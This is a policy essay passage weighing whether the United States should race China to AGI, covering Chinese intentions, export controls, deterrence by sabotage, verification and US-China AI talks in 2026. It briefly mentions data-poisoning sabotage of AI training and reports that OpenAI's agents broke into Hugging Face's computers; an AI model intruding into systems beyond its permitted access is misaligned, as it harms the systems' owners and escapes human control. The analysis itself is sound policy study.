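A state's influence on its rival matters most if the rival hasn't yet decided to race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China hadn't made that decision. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no evidence in public statements, investment or any concentration of resources that China was racing to AGI.

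Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target. Their main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aimed to get companies to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and thought the race to AGI was between American companies.

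Official plans from 2026 mostly fit this account. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). The target is to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. On AGI, the plan commits the country only to "explore development paths", in Transformer's translation. China's main economic planning agency compares AI with steam engines and electricity, which spread through an economy over decades. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who mentions it may not have a specific endpoint in mind.

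Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would need. The article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. But anyone can check the wording of the plans, and a national computing project would be hard to hide completely.

Private investment in China is also much smaller than in the United States. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

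Low spending is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because a country that can't buy enough advanced chips will spend less on data centres whatever its intentions. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficient models, wide adoption and robots partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. An adviser can't tell from spending alone how much of China's restraint would remain if the shortage ended.

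The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want AGI, and by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on AI that improves itself, as Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post surveying Chinese views. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Their ambitions matter because the government could adopt them quickly, given that its companies are only about seven months behind.

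Chinese leaders' statements are mixed. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping said that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In September, after Amodei and others had called for a slower pace, Beijing dismissed what it saw as American "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). VandeHei wrote that month that China's rulers worried far more about AI turning against the regime than about it ending humanity.

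That judgement soon needed revising, because in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

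The *Qiushi* article could make a race either more or less likely. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to fear an American lead, but also more reason to fear AI itself. In the RAND model, both A − B and c go up. If the United States raced now, it would draw attention to the danger of an American lead just as Chinese officials were starting to discuss the danger of AI itself.

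The Chinese government was probably not racing to AGI in late 2026, although some of its companies were trying to build it. I am much less confident about the next two years.

 That forecast depends partly on what the United States does, and its export controls are the clearest example so far.

### Export controls as signals

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer traces the policy partly to officials' belief that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The controls look defensive to Washington because they keep a dangerous capability from a rival, but Beijing can see them as an attempt to hold China down and as evidence that the Americans think AI will decide which country dominates.

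China has responded to American chip controls by trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home, as Chan told Congress. It has also put export controls on about half of 20 minerals important for AI and related technologies, according to VandeHei. Neither response is racing to AGI, but if China made its own advanced chips, it could race later without American permission. The American controls may therefore weaken China's ability to race now but strengthen it in ten years.

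It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, so it already wanted its own chips before the 2022 restrictions. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips a reason to buy domestic ones.

Controls can be worthwhile even if they provoke a race. Suppose they raise the chance that China races from 50 to 70 percent, but lower its chance of winning if it does race from 40 to 25 percent. The chance that China races and wins falls from 20 to 17.5 percent. The state has to weigh that small gain against a 20-point increase in the chance that China races, which brings added risk of accidents and war. The balance would be better if the United States could present the controls as a limit on military uses rather than as part of a race. That became harder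 in November 2026, when new curbs on AI chips further strained relations, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports.

### The German atomic bomb

Governments have misjudged rivals' programmes before. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German bomb.

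Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work. The project's budget was about 8 million Reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a thousand times as much, and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. American scientists achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, which the Germans never managed to do.

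Allied investigators found convincing evidence in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, that Germany had no atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody followed him. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and an adviser should expect an AGI project to acquire other purposes too.

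The original decision was still reasonable. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and coming second to Hitler would have been terrible. American secrecy kept the project from provoking Germany, so r and h were about equal. But the Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated the project, did respond. Stalin had approved a small programme during the war, and two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima he turned it into a crash effort. A calculation that included only Germany would have missed the most important response.

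### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a clearer case of a race against a rival that was barely competing. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962, but it had only four in 1961.

The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce but had too little evidence of what the government had decided to produce. The US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger missile programme, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961.

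The correction didn't stop the American build-up, which reached 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, then began a large build-up of its own and overtook the American total at the end of the decade. The United States now faced the large Soviet force that it had wrongly feared ten years earlier. Soviet leaders had motives besides the American build-up, including their humiliation over Cuba, so nobody can say how many of those missiles they would have built without it.

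The same mistake is possible with AI, because estimates of what China could do with its engineers and electricity are weak evidence of what its leaders have chosen to do. But both cases were false alarms, and an adviser who studied only those would become complacent. The Soviet Union misled other governments into underestimating its biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

### A rival with its own reasons

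Supporters of racing can reply that China's choice has little to do with American behaviour. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and youth unemployment stands at 19 percent, as VandeHei notes. AGI that could do the work of missing workers would be attractive to Beijing whatever the United States did. If so, h is nearly as high as r, and the United States gains very little from restraint.

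This is a strong argument that China will keep developing AI but a weaker one that it will race, because a government that wants robots in factories and care homes can have them without getting AGI first or skimping on safety. The economic motive would lead to a race only if Chinese leaders came to think that the first country to get AGI would keep most of the gains.

Another reply is that a rival may take restraint for weakness, as Sakharov expected Stalin to do if America paused work on the hydrogen bomb. In that case h could be higher than r, because a rival that sees its competitor hesitate may think it can win, while one that sees a determined leader with far more chips may give up. If r is 50 percent and h is 70 percent, racing scores 2.0 and restraint 0.9 with the third table's payoffs. With the final table's payoffs, racing scores 2.0 and restraint 1.5.

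Some rivals may also bargain only with a strong competitor. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe unless talks removed the threat from new Soviet ones. The Soviet Union refused American terms and walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983. Four years later it signed a treaty under which the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Supporters of the deployment say Moscow would never have given up its missiles for nothing. Critics point out that the agreement came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and that the years in between were among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

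The United States may already be strong enough to bargain in this way, given its lead in models and its much larger lead in computing power. Someone who accepts the NATO example therefore has a good reason to preserve that strength, but needs a further argument that the country must also race.

### Telling these views apart

Some observations would be much more likely if China were mainly responding to the United States than if it would race regardless.

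| What to watch | If China mainly responds to the United States | If China would race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| New state money for frontier AI | It follows American moves, such as new chip controls | It follows Chinese breakthroughs or economic trouble |
| Extra advanced chips | Most go to ordinary customers while relations are calm | Most go to the largest possible training runs |
| Open models | Companies keep publishing their best models unless tension rises | Companies stop publishing them without any new American pressure |
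| Arguments for a national AGI project | Its advocates cite American plans | Its advocates cite growth, ageing or the Party's security |
| A visible American slowdown | Spending on frontier models levels off | Spending continues to rise |

To test whether China bargains only with a strong competitor, an adviser could check whether its concessions follow American advances or American offers. The events of November 2026 don't show which they follow. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But the United States was ahead, tightening chip controls and talking to China at the same time, so any of these could have led China to agree. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi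 also called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the country ahead to accept limits, so Xi's call alone is weak evidence of what China would do if the United States agreed.

Even one imperfect observation can change the decision. Suppose an adviser thinks China is equally likely to be responsive, with an r of 80 percent and an h of 20 percent, or determined, with both at 80 percent. The average h is then 50 percent, and with the third table's payoffs restraint is slightly better than racing, at 1.5 against 1.4. Now suppose the United States visibly slows down for a few months. The chance that China levels off its spending on frontier models would be 60 percent if it is responsive and only 20 percent if it is determined.

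If spending levels off, the chance that China is responsive rises to 75 percent, the average h falls to 35 percent, and restraint scores 1.95. If spending keeps rising, the chance that China is responsive falls to 33 percent, the average h rises to 60 percent, and restraint scores 1.2, so the United States should race. A short slowdown could therefore be worthwhile for the information alone, provided that the United States can speed up again before China overtakes it. With a lead of about seven months, it could wait a few months to see whether spending levels off, but not a few years.

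## Comparing racing with deterrence, agreement and a deliberate slowdown

Racing is rational only if it beats the best available alternative, which may not be simply holding back. A state that fears its rival's AGI could also threaten to sabotage it, agree with the rival on limits, or stay ahead and use part of its lead for safety work. An adviser can judge each policy by how well it protects the state from a rival's dominance, how much it adds to the risk of war, how much time it gains for safety work, and what happens if the rival cheats.

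Racing does fairly well on protection, at least for a country that is already ahead, but badly on war and time. Its main attraction is that it doesn't rely on anyone's promises, so a rival can't exploit it by cheating.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project, so it has little reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

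The threat escalates in steps, and the attacker can pause at any of them to offer terms. A rival begins with espionage, then turns to covert sabotage, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data so that the developers blame a bug. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply. It can then attack physically with missiles or bombs, and finally threaten a wider war.

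Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone plans it, because states already have the cyber weapons and the motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count MAIM as a kind of racing, since each side slows the other and neither speeds up.

MAIM handles cheating well in principle, because a state that can find and disable a secret project doesn't have to trust its rival's word. It also gives a frightened government a less drastic option than preventive war, which it might otherwise be tempted to start during an AI race. But both advantages depend on the early steps working.

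### Where the threat could fail

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and two governments may disagree about which project has gone too far. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered this objection by proposing to draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. This is clearer than "a bid for dominance". But American companies already use AI to speed up their research, and the human share of the work could shrink month by month without any obvious moment for a rival to attack.

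Rivals also have to know how far a project has got. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, partly because a breakthrough in algorithms doesn't show up in satellite pictures of data centres. The proponents reply that intelligence agencies can also recruit employees and break into a company's communications. That was probably realistic given companies' security in 2025, but even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks.

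Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance and the other 95 are harmless. An agency correctly identifies 80 percent of the bids but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless projects. It would flag 4 bids and 9 or 10 harmless projects, so about 70 percent of the projects it flags would be harmless. A government could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more of the bids.

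Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage would stop progress in algorithms. Researchers keep what they have learned when a data centre burns down, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need for their next attempt. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, shows how limited the effects of covert sabotage can be. It destroyed roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

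Defenders of MAIM can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable, and that a state can repeat the sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors also pair deterrence with tight controls on advanced chips, which would make the damage harder to repair. But repeated attacks give a conflict more chances to escalate.

To reduce the danger of escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond at each step, and that they build the largest data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. It argues that if states maintain MAIM carefully, it can prevent escalation as well as discourage dangerous projects. This is plausible for a cyberattack that damages only chips, but much less so for a missile strike on American or Chinese soil, because neither government could be sure that the attack would end there.

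Better security makes this problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Most defences against sabotage also stop thieves from taking model weights. A state that relies on MAIM therefore has to leave its most valuable AI projects somewhat vulnerable to its main rival while protecting them from terrorists and criminals. A government would probably struggle to justify this to voters, and an AI company seems unlikely to agree to it.

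### What an agreement has to verify

An agreement could slow both sides without any attacks, if each could trust the other to keep it. The amount of verification this requires depends on which dilemma the states face.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gets a payoff of 3 instead of 5, so its only reason to race is doubt that the other side will comply. Without inspections, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 67 percent likely to race. If inspectors had an 80 percent chance of catching a racing rival early enough for the state to join in and get 1 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 91 percent, so even a very suspicious government could accept the agreement.

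Inspectors have to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma, because they also have to remove the temptation to cheat. In the version that supporters of racing describe, mutual restraint is worth 3, a successful cheat 4 and a mutual race 2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a better than even chance of catching it in time, which is far short of perfect verification.

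Detecting violations in time is the difficult part. Inspectors who take a year to notice a violation would help if AGI is ten years away but would be nearly useless if it could arrive within months. The country that is behind is also in a weaker position when it discovers that the other has cheated. China might therefore want stricter inspections than the United States does, although it has traditionally been more secretive.

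### Inspection and military secrets

Agreements to limit arms are much rarer than this reasoning suggests. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to convince its rival that it is keeping the agreement, but what it reveals may help the rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to reassure one side without endangering the other.

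Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the struggle over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had given up most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States find Iraqi leaders and defences. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on the regime.

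Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement could learn much that their own government would like to know. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, they might want to see its code, its model weights and the tasks its customers are running, some of which may be military. Even a list of data centres would identify targets for sabotage. Agreement and deterrence therefore conflict, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to keep inspectors out.

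Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend combining cooperation with deterrence, which may be possible if inspections come first and reveal little beyond the project being inspected. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, inspectors could examine it without seeing much else.

But an American company may use the same model, on the same chips, to answer customers' questions and to do its own AI research. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widespread in the economy and its military and civilian versions look alike. Inspectors then have to look closely at everything. Frontier AI, as companies build it today, seems to fit that description. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about the last stage if governments took over the most advanced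 work and moved it to separate sites.

Clever inspection methods can make more agreements possible. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Soviet Union assembled both at a factory in Votkinsk. American inspectors lived outside the factory for 13 years and used an X-ray machine at the gate to tell the two missiles apart without touring the factory or opening the missile canisters. AI verification needs a comparable measurement that reveals whether a forbidden activity is going on and almost nothing else.

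### Chips and data centres

Computing power is the most promising thing to measure. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but a frontier data centre contains tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and uses as much electricity as a city. In 2025, Epoch AI began publishing a map of the largest American sites, based on satellite images and building permits. Its analysts can estimate a site's power use from the cooling equipment on its roof. An intelligence agency can presumably do better, so neither country could easily hide a new data centre of this size.

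Keeping track of individual chips is harder. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The largest known AI cluster at the time, owned by xAI, had about 100,000 chips. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so they didn't form a secret cluster of that size, but they show how many chips can escape export controls.

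A count of chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in November. American records of foreign sales also don't cover chips that China makes itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking. If he is right, there is still time to design a system that covers Chinese factories, but Beijing would have to agree to it.

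Even a complete count of the chips wouldn't show what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, which could report on the computation without revealing the model. Two use monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the hardware. The other three depend on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

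A government that wants to cheat has to defeat all six methods. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and they were independent, together they would catch it 88 percent of the time. But a government could compromise several at once, for example by intimidating every employee who might talk, so the real figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or test many of the necessary devices.

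An adviser should therefore recommend funding research on strong verification now so that it is ready for later use. Even a state that intends to race benefits from this, because it may change its mind. The research also costs little compared with a single frontier data centre.

Some kinds of progress would remain hard to verify. As algorithms improve, a limit on chips that is safe today would have to become stricter each year. A rule that covers only training runs would also miss a company that runs a hundred thousand copies of an existing model as AI researchers. Inspectors would have to watch how companies both train and use their models, which raises the problem of secrets again.

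### Spending a lead on safety

A country in the lead can slow down on its own, as long as it stays far enough ahead. Its rival can't cheat, because there is no agreement to break. The size of the lead limits how much time the country can gain, and the United States leads by about seven months.

Suppose the government wants to keep two months of its lead in reserve. With a seven-month lead it can pause for five months, but if its lead is really only four months it can pause for two. It might get slightly more time because a rival that copies the leader slows down when there is less to copy. If China progressed only 70 percent as fast without new American models to learn from, a five-month pause would reduce the United States' lead by three and a half months.

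The leader may get more safety research out of this time by using it late, once AI can do much of the work. If AI made safety research five times as fast, a three-month pause would produce 15 months' worth of results at the current pace. This is a good reason to save most of the lead until AI is close to dangerous, but only for a state that will really stop at that point. Stopping will be harder then, because the prize will look closer too. A rival that stole the model during the pause could also use it to speed up its own work, so a late pause requires very good security.

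The United States would give up less by pausing early because it has more computing power than China. It could keep building data centres while its companies stopped training larger models, and use the extra chips to rebuild its lead if China came too close.

No government has tried this, but Anthropic has tried something like it on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

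The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic, whose staff get more time to fix problems before the next model exists. But it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time. A government that wanted months would need every leading American company to slow down, including in research.

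On the same day, OpenAI proposed a way to coordinate such a slowdown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Such an agreement would give the companies the capability restraint Carlsmith describes, because each would know that stopping at the limit didn't mean losing to a competitor.

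OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better, and a score of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A company could report this single number without revealing its weights or methods, as a solution to Coe and Vaynman's problem requires.

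Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a model improves by trial and error at tasks, so it can become much more capable without predicting text any better. These are serious objections to perplexity but not to shared limits. A group of tests that companies can't see in advance would be harder to game, though somebody independent would have to run them.

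Neither company's plan binds China. If the American companies all stopped at the same limit, Chinese developers could catch up within months. The limit would last only if Chinese developers also accepted it or the US government was willing to give up its lead.

### Putting the policies on one scale

The next table extends the earlier sheet of invented estimates and keeps its values of +100 for domination, −60 for a seizure of power at home and −100 for every other outcome. The first two rows repeat the earlier probabilities, and the other rows are guesses about how each policy might change them.

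| Policy | State dominates | Rival subjugates it | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 23.9% | 10.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% | 0.5% | −24 |
| Holding back | 19.4% | 19.4% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% | −25 |
| Leader's slowdown | 20% | 14% | 26% | 6% | 0.3% | −24 |
| Deterrence by sabotage | 8% | 8% | 20% | 3% | 2% | −24 |
| Agreement, kept | 5% | 5% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% | −13 |
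| Agreement, secretly broken by the rival | 8% | 35% | 28% | 2% | 0.3% | −57 |

The first four totals are too close to choose between, given how rough the inputs are. Deterrence falls behind racing if its risk of nuclear war is 3 percent rather than 2, and the leader's slowdown falls behind racing if the risk of subjugation is 15 percent rather than 14.

An agreement that both sides keep scores much better than racing, but the guesses are for an agreement that works. On these numbers, an agreement that might be broken still beats racing as long as the chance that the rival cheats without being caught in time is below about 26 percent. If there were a 50 percent chance that China would try to cheat, inspectors would need to have at least a 50 percent chance of catching it in time. Someone who expects a repeat of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme might put the chance of an attempt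 at 90 percent, in which case inspectors would need about a 70 percent chance of catching it in time.

Deterrence, agreement and a deliberate slowdown can also support one another. A leading state that slows down while it negotiates shows that it is serious, and its remaining lead limits the damage if the rival cheats. States could threaten to respond with sabotage if inspectors find a violation. Racing works against an agreement because it uses up the time that negotiators and engineers need to make verification work.

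### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, though not yet about limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believe the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight is a reason for even a racing state to take part.

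In September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments then published the results.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the dialogue isn't necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense.

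China's version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but refers to AI throughout. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the American term. The dialogue and the channel are the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese text. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

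Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent expected that in November the United States and China would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would have been directly useful for safety, and each government would have learned something about how careful the other was.

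The pledge that Bessent announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 was about weapons, and he gave two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in every military decision that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second is much weaker because it would allow an AI system to choose targets during an operation that a general had approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

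The Chinese accounts don't mention the pledge, the incident channel or an exchange on testing models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language account, Trump names super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. China may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, but an adviser can't rely on a promise that only one side has published.

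The September and November agreements could still reduce the risk of war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable warning could prevent retaliation. The military pledge would make a war between automated systems less likely if both armies follow it.

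But a country could keep these agreements and still develop AGI as fast as it can, because they set no limit on training, research or the number of chips and provide for no inspections. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military pledge and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions three days before the leaders met.

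Real restraint might involve much more, as in a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, well below what GPT-4's training probably used in 2022. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a site that inspectors could monitor. Few governments would accept these terms today, and a less strict treaty might be enough. But any treaty that slowed a race would need some limit and some way to check compliance.

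Governments have sometimes started with smaller agreements. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement didn't limit missiles, but each side could compare the other's notices with what its own satellites and radars detected. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The United States and China would give up little by promising to announce very large training runs in advance, and each could begin to check the other's announcements against the data centres it can already see from space.
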